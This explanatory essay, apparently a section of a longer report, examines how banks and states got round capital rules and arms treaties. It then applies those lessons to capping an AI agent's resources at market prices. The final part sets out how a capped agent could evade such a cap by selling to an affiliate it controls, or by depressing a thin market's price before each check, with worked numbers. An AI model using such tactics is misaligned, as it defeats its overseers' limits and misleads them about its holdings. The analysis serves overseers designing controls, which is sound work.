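A bank could also keep its loans and change their risk weight with a derivative, a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a loan. In a credit default swap, the seller collects a regular fee and pays the buyer if borrowers default. The seller takes on much the same risk as a lender without lending, so a cap on the assets it holds wouldn't cover that risk.

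The insurer AIG sold such swaps to European banks through a French subsidiary, Banque AIG. Under Basel I, a claim on a bank carried a risk weight of only 20%, so a loan guaranteed by a bank carried a lower weight than the loan alone. In the internal memo *Regulatory Capital Transactions*, Habayeb (2008) put the total at $379 billion at the end of 2007, of which $230 billion covered company loans and $149 billion covered mortgages.

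For the company loans that remained in early 2008, AIG owed nothing until losses exceeded 24.7% of the pool on average. The historical loss rate was 0.01%. On $100 of loans, a bank kept the first $24.70 of losses and passed on only losses beyond that, which were very unlikely. Yet the risk weight on the other $75.30 fell from 100% to 20%, which cut the required capital for the whole pool from $8 to about $3.20. At the standard weights, all the swaps together would have reduced the banks' capital requirements by about $18 billion.

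Habayeb states that the fees depended on how much capital a swap released and how badly the buyer needed it, rather than on market prices for credit risk. In December 2007 the German lender Hypo Real Estate agreed to pay 0.3% a year. Assuming the loans had carried the full weight, the bank paid about 4.7 cents a year for each dollar of capital released, which was the implied price of getting round the cap.

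The memo's best evidence is that banks promptly cancelled $54 billion of the swaps after Basel II took effect across the European Union in January 2008. The new rules required little capital for the safest slice of a loan pool. The banks cancelled even though the credit crisis had made such protection more expensive elsewhere, and the cancelled contracts included one on the company loans with the highest default rate, 5.1%. AIG had an interest in this account, because it supported valuing the swaps as a minor liability. But banks that wanted insurance are unlikely to have given up a cheap policy in the middle of a crisis.

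AIG nearly failed that September, mainly because of losses on other business, including swaps on American mortgage securities. According to the US Government Accountability Office, the authorities made more than $182 billion available to support it. Without that rescue, banks that still relied on the European swaps might again have needed capital against their loans when it was hardest to raise.

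### When the banks choose the weights

Basel II also let large banks use their own statistical models. A bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default, and an official formula converts the estimate into a weight. With standard assumptions about recoveries and maturity, a company loan gets a weight of about 92% if the bank reports a default probability of 1%, and about 115% if it reports 2%. A bank that reports 1% when the true probability is 2% can therefore hold a fifth less capital than it should.

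German banks switched to model-based regulation at different times, which let researchers compare loans under the old and new systems. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they stood to gain more from it. In an earlier version, *The limits of model-based regulation*, they calculated that the models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the model-based system had lower risk weights, even though they defaulted more often and lost more money. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that loan officers knew they were riskier than the models estimated. An honest modelling mistake might explain an average error, but it wouldn't explain why the error was larger when banks had more to gain from underreporting.

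### Weights that remove the incentive to shift

The section on weighted totals discussed which weights stop conversions from raising the total. But a bank can take more risk while keeping its total constant, by changing what it holds. Rochet (1992), in *Capital requirements and the behaviour of commercial banks*, worked out which weights remove the incentive to do this.

Suppose a bank values expected profit and dislikes variance, and its assets' returns are uncorrelated. Let μᵢ be the expected return on asset i above the bank's borrowing cost, σᵢ² the variance of that return, wᵢ the asset's weight and γ the bank's dislike of risk. Under a binding cap the bank holds

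xᵢ = (μᵢ − λwᵢ) / (γσᵢ²)

where λ is the profit it would gain from one more unit of room under the cap. If the weights are proportional to the expected returns, so that wᵢ = cμᵢ, every holding shrinks by the same factor, 1 − λc. The bank gets smaller but keeps the same mix. With any other weights, it cuts back most on assets that earn little for their weight.

For example, suppose a safe asset earns 1% above the borrowing cost, a risky one earns 4%, and an uncapped bank would hold 100 dollars of each. If a regulator gives both assets a weight of 1 and caps the weighted total at 100 dollars, the bank holds 20 dollars of the safe asset and 80 of the risky one. Its size halves, but the standard deviation of its dollar returns falls by only 28%. If the weights are instead 1 and 4 and the cap is 250 dollars, the bank holds 50 dollars of each asset, and the standard deviation falls by half.

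The same reasoning works for correlated assets. In the capital asset pricing model, a standard theory of investment, an asset's expected return above the safe rate is proportional to its systematic risk, the part that moves with the whole market and investors can't diversify away. *Design of Risk Weights* (Glasserman and Kang, 2014) therefore summarises Rochet's rule as setting each asset's weight in proportion to its systematic risk.

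Regulators have never set weights this way, and doing so would be hard because systematic risk changes and they would have to estimate it. Rochet noted that the rule can fail when shareholders have limited liability. A bank with hardly any capital left has little to lose and may gamble under any weights, so he also suggested a minimum amount of capital. His weights also do nothing about conduits, because they can apply only to risks that the regulator counts.

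### A second limit beside the first

After the crisis, regulators added a leverage ratio without risk weights to the existing risk-weighted capital ratio. The new international standard, Basel III, requires core capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposure, which includes many commitments and derivatives that don't appear as ordinary assets.

The table shows the most that a bank with 8 dollars of capital could hold if it put everything into one kind of asset. It treats all capital alike and leaves out the extra buffers that real banks must hold.

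| Holding | Weighted limit (8%) | Leverage limit (3%) | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds, weight 0% | No limit | $267 | $267 |
| Mortgages, weight 50% | $200 | $267 | $200 |
| Company loans, weight 100% | $100 | $267 | $100 |
| Company loans that a model weighs at 20% | $500 | $267 | $267 |

Neither limit works well alone, because the weighted limit lets a bank pile up assets rated safe by regulators or its own model, and the leverage limit lets it fill its balance sheet with risky loans. With both in place, a bank that understates the weight of company loans can hold at most 2.67 times the proper amount, however wrong its model is. The leverage limit becomes the stricter of the two when a bank's average weight falls below 3/8, or 37.5%.

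A bank's weighted capital ratio is its plain ratio divided by its average weight, so a falling average weight can make a thinly capitalised bank look strong. Cathcart, El-Jahel and Jabbour note that American banks had considerably more capital by the official measure before the 2007 crisis than before the 1990–91 recession. They explain this puzzle by how the weights link the two ratios.

A second limit doesn't help where it has the same gap as the first. American banks already had to meet a leverage test before 2007, but it covered only assets on the balance sheet. To keep a conduit off the balance sheet, a bank had to sell the conduit's expected loss to an outsider. Defaults had been rare, so the expected loss was tiny. By one estimate that Acharya and colleagues cite, the notes that banks sold for this purpose amounted to 0.1% of the conduits' assets. By selling about 10 cents of these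 notes, a bank could keep 100 dollars of mortgages out of both the leverage test and the risk-weighted one.

Regulators also limit how far banks can lower their risk-weighted totals by using their own models. Under a 2017 agreement, the total a bank uses must eventually be at least 72.5% of the total under the standard weights. The European Union set this floor at 50% in 2025 and plans to raise it to 72.5% in 2030. The floor prevents only large understatements. If the standard total is 100 and an accurate model would give 95, a bank can still report 76. American law is stricter, and since 2010 has required large banks to meet the capital requirement under the standard weights, regardless of their models' results.

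An earlier floor was based on the Basel I risk weights, so it had the side effect of preserving some of the demand for getting round them. During the move to Basel II, European banks' capital requirements couldn't fall below 95% of the Basel I level in the first year, 90% in the second and 80% in the third. The French bank BNP told AIG in February 2008 that it was keeping its swaps until the Basel I requirements had phased out.

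### Distortions from the leverage limit

Once the leverage limit binds, a government bond needs as much capital as a company loan and usually earns less. A bank with 8 dollars of capital and 267 dollars of government bonds can replace 100 dollars of the bonds with company loans before it reaches the weighted limit. This shift occurs in Rochet's model. Glasserman and Kang cite two earlier papers that concluded a simple leverage limit could increase risk. Critics of the second paper objected that it assumed banks could buy and sell their own equity as easily as any other asset.

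European evidence suggests that the shift is real but small. Michael Grill and colleagues at the European Central Bank found that banks tightly constrained by the leverage ratio took somewhat more risk, but that their extra capital more than offset it. The Mercatus Center has argued for using the leverage ratio alone, saying that it has little effect on which assets banks choose. In Rochet's model, that would be true only if all assets had similar systematic risk, so the weighted limit seems worth keeping to guard against the shift.

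The leverage ratio also discourages safe, low-margin business. Large banks buy and sell US government bonds and lend against them, which takes up a lot of balance sheet for little profit. When these bonds became hard to trade in March 2020, the Federal Reserve temporarily left them out of the largest banks' leverage ratio. Where regulators checked the ratio only on the last day of each quarter, some banks cut their lending against bonds just before that day and resumed it afterwards.

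### The 2025 rule change and private credit

In November 2025, American regulators loosened the leverage limit for the country's eight largest banking groups, citing the bond market. The parent companies previously needed core capital equal to 5% of total exposure, and their main banks needed 6%. Under the new rule, which took full effect in April 2026, a parent needs 3% plus half of its surcharge for systemic importance, and its banks need at most 4%. A parent with a 2% surcharge therefore needs 4%, so $4 of its capital can now support $100 of assets instead of $80.

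The regulators wanted the leverage ratio to be a backstop and the weighted ratio to bind in normal times. If a group's weighted requirement is 12%, the leverage limit used to bind when its average weight fell below 42%, and now binds only below 33%. The regulators estimate that requirements fell by less than 2% for the parent companies but by over $200 billion for the banks they own. Much of that money has to stay within the groups, because the parents' weighted requirements still apply. The change should make it cheaper to hold government bonds, but it also lets a bank hold a quarter more of any asset whose official weight is too low.

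Changing the weights has proved harder. A proposal in July 2023 would have stopped large American banks from using their own models for credit risk and raised their capital requirements by about 16%. Banks campaigned against it, and regulators abandoned that version.

Much lending to mid-sized companies has moved to private credit funds, which lend money from investors such as pension funds and insurers. Banks often lend to these funds. A bank that lends $100 directly to a company needs $8 of capital at Basel I's ratio. If a fund makes the loan with $50 from its investors and $50 from a bank, and the bank structures its share as a senior claim on a pool of such loans, that share can qualify for a risk weight of 20%. The bank then needs only 80 cents of capital. Federal Reserve economists found that large banks' commitments to private credit funds grew from about $8 billion in 2013 to about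 $95 billion at the end of 2024.

This resembles the conduits, except that the fund's investors lose their 50 dollars before the bank loses anything. Sergey Chernenko, Robert Ialenti and David Scharfstein studied business development companies, a type of fund that lends to mid-sized firms, and found that most had far more capital than a bank would need for the same loans. Moving loans to such funds therefore transfers most of the risk, and on this evidence the low weight on the bank's share is at least partly justified. The low weight would be less justified if the funds borrowed more, or if banks felt obliged to rescue funds they had sponsored.

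These funds have grown partly because they can lend faster and on more flexible terms, not only because of capital rules. But there is good evidence that restrictions on banks also contribute. In 2013 American regulators issued guidance against risky loans to heavily indebted companies. Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos found that the largest banks eventually cut this lending, and that other lenders took it up and then borrowed more from banks.

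## Arms control limits and what states built instead

States often have to judge from a distance whether a rival is complying with an arms treaty, so many treaties have limited something large and easy to count, such as battleships or missile silos. These treaties left states free to build other weapons, so they offer a test of the objection to capping one resource. The test is whether the capped quantity fell, whether total military power fell with it, and whether what states built instead was as good as what the treaty limited.

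### Why treaties limit what outsiders can count

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why two rivals seldom agree to limits that would preserve the balance of power and save them both money. A state could address its rival's fear of cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, but inspectors who can prove it has no forbidden weapons may also learn things that would help the rival in a war.

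In their model, one state might arm in secret while a rival watches it. In each period, an attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the rival still detects it with probability τ. Let G be how much better off the state would be newly armed than punished. Let S be the surplus that the treaty creates by sparing both sides a race, all of which the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discount for waiting one period, the treaty can deter secret cheating if

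[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. If S is 20, G is 60 and k is 1, the rival needs to detect only one failed attempt in six when λ is 10%, but 44% of them when λ is 20%. Inspections raise τ, but past some point they reveal so much that the rival would rather attack or arm than keep the treaty. If that point comes before τ is high enough, no treaty is possible.

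The difficulty of monitoring explains fairly well which forces the great powers limited between the world wars. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so spies and newspapers were enough to monitor them. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because civilian factories could switch to making warplanes and conscription could quickly expand an army. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen.

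Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, adds that states agree most easily on weapons that matter least to the balance between them. By 1922, when the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships, many Americans already thought the battleship was past its peak. States that choose their own caps will therefore tend to cap weapons they can do without, so treaties may make caps look weaker than outside-imposed caps would be.

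### Battleships, cruisers and aircraft carriers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore wider than 16 inches (treaty text on ibiblio, an online archive). According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan accepted a lower total than the United States partly because the treaty would also shrink the American fleet.

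| | Capital ships (1922) | Aircraft carriers (1922) | Cruisers with 8-inch guns (1930) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons | 18 ships |
| Britain | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons | 15 ships |
| Japan | 315,000 tons | 81,000 tons | 12 ships |
| France | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons | No limit |
| Italy | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons | No limit |

The 1922 treaty allowed any number of smaller warships, provided that none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns wider than 8 inches. The negotiators had also discussed limiting the number of ships, but Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, says they dropped the idea when the dispute grew too heated. The maximum size soon became standard. By 1930 Britain and its dominions had built or begun 15 of these large cruisers, and Japan 12. Britain came to regret the high limit. It wanted 70 cruisers to police its empire and couldn't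 afford that many at full size, according to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the caps to cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies, and postponed new battleships until after 1936. Because it limited cruisers with 8-inch guns more tightly than those with 6-inch guns, Japan and the United States designed large cruisers with fifteen guns of about 6 inches. A shell's weight grows roughly with the cube of its width, so a salvo from fifteen 6-inch guns weighs about as much as one from six 8-inch guns, and the 6-inch guns fire at least twice as fast. Japan refitted its fifteen-gun cruisers with 8-inch guns after the treaties had lapsed.

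Capital ship tonnage, the capped quantity, fell. According to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025), the limits required the five navies to scrap over 1.6 million tons of capital ships, old and new. Cruisers replaced only part of that. The London treaty allowed a total of about 435,000 tons of 8-inch cruisers, which were weaker ton for ton. A 16-inch shell weighs about eight times as much as an 8-inch one, so matching one battleship's salvo would take about eight cruisers, or 80,000 tons of ships instead of 35,000. But cruisers were better for protecting trade, because eight of them could guard eight convoys. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade while continuing to arm in other ways.

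The aircraft carrier proved a much better substitute. The treaty also capped carriers, but the navies had so few that most of the allowance was unused. The US Navy notes that each signatory could also convert two capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which were among the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. Most naval officers would have chosen a battleship over a carrier in 1922, but by 1942 that preference had reversed.

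### More warheads on the same missiles

SALT I, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972, froze the number of silos for intercontinental missiles and launch tubes for submarine missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the silo limits as 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. By retiring older launchers, the United States could increase its submarine tubes from 656 to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950.

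Launchers were a natural thing to count because satellites could see them. Coe and Vaynman argue that a proposed freeze failed in 1964 for lack of good satellites. But a satellite can't see how many warheads a missile carries, and SALT I didn't limit warheads. Both countries were developing MIRVs, which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. According to the Naval Submarine League, the American Minuteman III, deployed from 1970, carried three warheads, and the submarine missile Poseidon, deployed from 1971, could carry ten. The warhead counts below come from Historical Statistics of the United States.

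| United States | 1970 | 1972 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| Warheads for land-based missiles | 1,306 | 1,726 | 2,251 |
| Warheads for submarine missiles | 1,630 | 3,276 | 5,477 |
| Total missile warheads | 2,936 | 5,002 | 7,728 |

The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles, according to Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*. The capped quantity stayed roughly level while the power of both arsenals grew. A three-warhead missile was also a better weapon than the one it replaced, and a cheaper way to add warheads than building two more missiles and silos.

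American MIRVs were already in service before the agreement, so it would be wrong to conclude that the cap caused this growth. The freeze barely constrained the United States. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), the government's own briefing paper, says that the country had no plans for more land-based launchers. The freeze did stop a Soviet build-up of silos, and may have made MIRVs more attractive to the Soviet Union as a result.

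The negotiators had expected the shift to warheads. In 1969, Gerard Smith, head of the American arms control agency, had argued for banning MIRVs. He warned that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, welcomed this prospect because he expected the United States to win a competition in technology. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) treats seeking an advantage as one of three ordinary aims of arms control negotiations, along with disarmament and stability.

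Kissinger's advantage did not last, and the new race was more dangerous than the old one. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be confident of destroying it. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys 500 silos and has no land-based missiles left. With three, it can destroy all 1,000 silos using 667 missiles and keep 333. Each side then has a reason to fire first in a crisis. In practice that reason was weaker, because submarines at sea would survive to retaliate.

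In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a framework for the next treaty. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* gives its limits as 2,400 missile launchers and bombers on each side, up to 1,320 of which could carry MIRVs. By then it was too late to prevent MIRVs, and the United States never ratified the treaty that followed.

### New START and the bomber that counts as one warhead

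Later agreements limited warheads as well, so a country could no longer escape the limit by putting more of them on each missile. New START, which took effect in February 2011, gave the United States and Russia seven years to reduce their arsenals to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers to a combined 800. The United States declared 1,800 warheads and 882 deployed launchers at the start, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strategic Arsenal Slowly Coming Down*. Both countries met the limits on time.

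New START counted the actual warheads on each missile, but it counted every nuclear bomber as one warhead. The Nuclear Weapon Archive lists loads of 20 weapons for an American B-52 and 16 for a B-2. It lists 56 B-52s and 16 B-2s as ready for combat before the treaty. The treaty would have counted those 72 aircraft as 72 warheads, although together they could carry 1,376.

Under a joint cap, a weapon on a full B-52 counted one twentieth as much as a weapon on a missile. The low weight made sense because bombers don't normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, so inspectors would have found nothing to count. Bombers also take hours to reach their targets and can turn back, which makes them poorly suited to a surprise attack. A low weight encourages both sides to keep more of their weapons on bombers, but the total then understates how many they could launch.

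Warheads in storage didn't count toward the limits. The United States, for instance, left one warhead on each land-based missile of a type designed to carry three, and it could put some back. The two countries' deployed arsenals therefore shrank by more than the arsenals they could have assembled. A stored warhead is as powerful as any other once it is on a missile, but reloading a whole force takes long enough for a rival to notice and respond.

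Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, which ruled out further inspections. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* says that both countries then undertook to keep to the numerical limits voluntarily. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump called the offer a good idea but apparently never replied.

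New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no limits on their nuclear arsenals for the first time in decades (Sobhan, 2026, *New START*). Trump called for a new treaty instead of an extension. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cites reports that the two sides had agreed to keep talking, but describes both as poised to deploy more weapons. Loading stored warheads is the quickest way to do so. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, warns that Russia could pull ahead in a race to load them (Arms Control Association, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

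### Five caps at once

Unlike SALT I, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in November 1990, set separate limits on five types of weapon. Between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, each alliance could have at most 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. An alliance that gave up tanks couldn't exceed its artillery limit to compensate. Because the treaty counted each type separately, it didn't need the weights that a joint cap would use to combine tanks and helicopters into one total.

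Five caps required far more inspection than one. The 1987 treaty that banned medium-range missiles had shown that inspection could be tolerable. Coe and Vaynman describe how American negotiators dropped their demand for access to any site at any time and proposed a sensor at a missile factory. The sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

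The Soviet Union still got around the five caps, by moving and reclassifying weapons rather than switching to other kinds. Before signing, it moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty didn't apply. It also transferred three army divisions to the navy and claimed that their equipment no longer counted. Other signatories objected, and in 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to make matching cuts elsewhere.

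By the end of 1995 the signatories had eliminated more than 50,000 weapons. Total military power in Europe fell too, although much of that would have happened without a treaty, since the Warsaw Pact and then the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The treaty's main aim was to prevent surprise attacks, and tanks beyond the Urals were clearly a worse substitute for launching one, since they would have to cross Russia by train before they could attack Germany. Russia stopped applying the treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, after which NATO members suspended it.

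### Whether a diverted race is a safer one

Huntington accepted that disarmament treaties mostly direct arms competition "into other channels", and thought this could be a good thing. He distinguished quantitative races, in which each side builds more of the same weapons, from qualitative ones, in which each side replaces its weapons with better types. A quantitative race takes a growing share of a country's money and people, so governments stir up hostility to justify it. A qualitative race mostly replaces existing weapons, so spending need not rise. British naval spending, for example, fell from £35.5 million to £32.2 million in the five years around the introduction of the *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete.

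New types of weapon also tend to narrow the leading state's advantage. In 1908 Britain had 63 of the older battleships to Germany's 26, but it had authorised only 12 of the new type to Germany's 9. Huntington thought rough equality made war less likely, so he favoured caps on numbers that did not restrict innovation. But a new type can make a cap ineffective. A treaty that fixed the ratio of older battleships in 1904 would have limited very little by 1908.

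The historical evidence for his view is thin. Editors who reprinted the essay in 1987 added a table of the twelve completed races he listed. Of the six they class as purely quantitative, four ended in war, compared with one of the other six. But they count the naval race between Britain and Germany as one that "petered out" in 1912, two years before the countries went to war. Twelve cases are also too few to settle the matter, and a government that already expects a war soon has good reason to build more of the weapons that already work.

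MIRVs don't fit neatly into either of his categories. They were a new technology, as he would have wished, but they multiplied the number of warheads and gave an advantage to whichever side fired first. Whether leaving innovation free makes an arms race safer therefore depends on which innovations are available, and in 1972 both governments could see that MIRVs were coming.

Treaties that only divert an arms race can also be defended on broader grounds. *Arms Control and Arms Race*, an encyclopedia article, lists three aims of arms control: making war less likely, making it less destructive and making preparation for it cheaper. None of these requires total military power to fall. In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) argues that the agreements between Washington and Moscow kept the nuclear race from getting worse. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe the race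 that would have happened without them.

These aims can conflict, particularly when a treaty pushes states towards costlier weapons. START II, which the United States and Russia signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never took effect. Under such a ban, a country that wanted 3,000 land-based warheads would need 3,000 missiles and silos instead of 1,000. If it built them, it would have the same firepower at a much higher cost. But a rival attacking with single-warhead missiles would again use up two missiles for each one it destroyed, so neither side would gain by firing first.

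## A joint cap valued at market prices or official weights

A joint cap needs a weight for every resource, and many resources already have a market price that can serve as one. The overseer can value everything an agent holds at its current market price, add up the values and limit the sum. If an agent has $40,000 in cash and 10,000 prepaid hours on H100 chips when the going rate is $3 an hour, the total is $70,000. Nobody has to negotiate the weights, and they change when conversion rates change. In a busy market, the weights fall inside the valid range between selling and buying prices, so ordinary trades can't raise the total.

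The weakness of this cap is that the agent gains when its holdings look cheap. Each dollar cut from their valuation lets the agent hold another dollar's worth of other resources.

### Whether compute has a market price

Published prices for compute are new. The data firm Silicon Data publishes daily indexes of rental prices for Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. In August CME Group (2026), a Chicago exchange company, announced that it would launch futures on both indexes on 5 October. A futures contract pays out according to a price on a later date. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* gives the contract size as 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month, which was worth about $2,000 at October's H100 rate.

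That launch hasn't happened. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, extended its review to 9 November, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), and later to 8 January 2027. In Europe, a venue regulated in Cyprus has listed compute futures for professional traders, according to a press release of 3 December, *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue*, which gives no trading volumes. The prediction market Kalshi may have offered a similar product earlier. CME's chief executive complained that it was already doing so, according to Bautzer (2026) in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, but 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫* mentions only Kalshi's plans.

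The CFTC's worries about these contracts apply equally to a cap. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes a fragmented market where buyers and sellers agree most prices in private and a few large companies may have a lot of pricing power. The CFTC asks whether a provider could manipulate an index by changing its posted rate, by steering capacity towards or away from a venue whose prices the index uses, or by declining to trade while the index's publisher collects prices. An agent that sets prices for a cloud company could do all three.

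Futures are also awkward to count. Apart from a deposit, a new contract costs nothing, so its market value is zero. An agent that bought 100 of CME's contracts would gain $73,000 if rents rose by $1 an hour, but the purchase would not change its total. The overseer would need a separate limit on such positions.

### Selling cheaply to an affiliate

The closest precedent for understating the value of holdings is transfer pricing, which is how a company prices sales between its own parts. A company that sells an asset to its subsidiary controls both sides of the sale. If the subsidiary pays a lower tax rate, a low price shifts future profits to where they are taxed less. Tax authorities therefore require an arm's-length price, the price unrelated parties would have agreed on. An agent could likewise sell a valuable dataset for $100 to a second agent that it controls. The dataset would no longer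 count toward the first agent's total, and the recorded sale would be evidence that the second agent's holding is worth only $100.

Facebook's dealings with its Irish subsidiary show how hard it is to check such a price. According to the U.S. Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), the two made a cost-sharing agreement in September 2010. Facebook kept the right to use its existing platform technology in the United States and Canada, and the subsidiary acquired the right to use it everywhere else. Facebook valued what the subsidiary owed at $6.3 billion, while Weaver's *A Tale of Two Wins* reports that the Internal Revenue Service valued it at $19.9 billion.

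In May 2025 the court arrived at $7.786 billion. BDO's *IRS vs Facebook* explains that the judge accepted the IRS's method, which values an asset by the income it should bring in, but rejected its financial projections and discount rates. A discount rate is the percentage by which income loses value for each year of waiting. An asset that earns $1 billion a year forever is worth $20 billion at a rate of 5% but only $10 billion at 10%.

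By the court's estimate, Facebook had undervalued the rights by 19%, and the IRS had overvalued them by much more. This doesn't prove that Facebook undervalued them on purpose. An overseer should worry more that two well-funded sides disagreed by a factor of three, and that the court ruled almost 15 years after the deal.

The IRS has since tried to adjust such prices in hindsight. TaxProf Blog's *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court* (2025) describes a new demand for $16 billion in taxes and penalties for 2017 to 2019, which Meta, as Facebook is now called, is contesting. The case would test the agency's power to make such adjustments periodically. The IRS argues that the 2025 ruling doesn't bar them, as Moses reports in *IRS Says Meta Pricing Adjustments Not Barred By Prior Ruling* (2026). An overseer could also revalue a dataset once its earnings were known, but by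 then the agent would have had years to use the extra room under the cap.

### Moving the price itself

An agent can also change the reference price. The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) set the interest on trillions of dollars of loans and derivatives. Each day a panel of banks estimated what they would pay to borrow, and the administrator dropped the highest and lowest estimates and averaged the rest. Traders at Barclays asked colleagues to adjust the bank's estimates, and in 2012 American and British authorities fined the bank about $450 million. A trader who owed three months' interest at LIBOR on $10 billion would save $250,000 if the rate fell by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

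In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg moved a price much further on Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform that lent against customers' holdings. He used one of his accounts to sell another a large bet that the platform's own thinly traded token would rise. He then bought the token on the exchanges that supplied Mango's price feed, and its price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. He borrowed about $110 million against the bet's paper profit. A jury convicted him of fraud and manipulation, but a judge threw out the verdicts in 2025.

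Neither case involved a cap. The Barclays traders wanted profits on derivatives, and during the financial crisis the bank also wanted to look healthy. Eisenberg wanted his holdings to look expensive. But a capped agent could use the same methods to make its own holdings look cheap.

Suppose the cap is $100,000. An agent holds $50,000 in cash and 10,000 transferable credits, each good for an hour on a specialised chip. The last trade was at $5, so the agent is at the cap. Few people trade these credits, and every 100 the agent sells lowers the price by 25 cents.

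| | Credits | Price | Cash | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | $5 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| After selling 800 credits | 9,200 | $3 | $53,200 | $80,800 |
| After keeping $19,200 of new earnings | 9,200 | $3 | $72,400 | $100,000 |
| After the price recovers | 9,200 | $5 | $72,400 | $118,400 |

The agent sold credits worth $5 each for an average of $4. It lost $800 and gained $19,200 of room under the cap, so each dollar of room cost about 4 cents. If the overseer checks monthly, the agent has to repeat the sale just before each check. If the agent secretly controls the buyer, it loses only the trading fees.

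In this kind of market, the room gained for each dollar lost is 2N/s − 1, where N is the number of credits the agent holds and s is the number it sells. Here that is 24. In a market ten times deeper, the agent would have to sell 8,000 credits to push the price down to $3, and each dollar lost would gain only $1.50 of room. In a market a hundred times deeper, selling all 10,000 would lower the price by just 25 cents. The attack is therefore mainly a danger when the agent holds much more than the market usually trades, which is more likely for specialised data or chips than for H100 time.

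### Large holdings and missing prices

Even a genuine market price can be the wrong weight, because it applies to the next unit traded, not the whole holding. In the example, the price would fall to zero once the agent had sold 2,000 credits, so the agent could raise at most $5,000, a tenth of the holding's recorded value. A price can also understate a large holding. If a company has 100 voting shares that trade at $10 each, 51 of them count as $510 but give their owner control of all the company's assets.

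Trust and private knowledge have no market price. International accounting standards forbid a company to list a reputation it has built itself as an asset, because nobody can measure its cost reliably. If another company buys the business, the buyer records what it paid for that reputation. An overseer who followed the same rule would give an agent's own reputation a weight of zero until somebody bought it, which would give the agent an incentive to build one.

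### Totals that change when holdings don't

Suppose an agent owns compute that a provider will deliver in ten years and that will then be worth $10,000. The compute is worth $7,441 today at an interest rate of 3%, and $4,632 at 8%. If rates rise from 3% to 8%, the agent gains about $2,800 of room under the cap, although nothing it owns has changed.

Economists in Cambridge, England, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, argued about this problem from the 1950s to the 1970s. Joan Robinson, on the English side, objected that textbooks treated "capital" as a single quantity without giving its unit. Looms and ships can be added together only by value, and their value depends on the rate of interest. A theory that explains the rate of interest by the quantity of capital therefore risks being circular.

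In 1966 Paul Samuelson, on the American side, accepted an important part of the criticism and illustrated it with two ways of making champagne. One takes 7 units of labour two years before the sale. The other takes 2 units three years before and 6 units one year before. If a unit of labour costs 1 and the interest rate is r, the costs at the time of sale are

7(1 + r)² and 2(1 + r)³ + 6(1 + r)

The first method is cheaper when r is below 50%, the second when r is between 50% and 100%, and the first again above 100%. Economists call this reswitching, and because of it, nobody can rank the two methods by how much capital they use without first choosing an interest rate. For the same reason, which of two agents has more invested in half-finished projects may depend on the interest rate the overseer uses.

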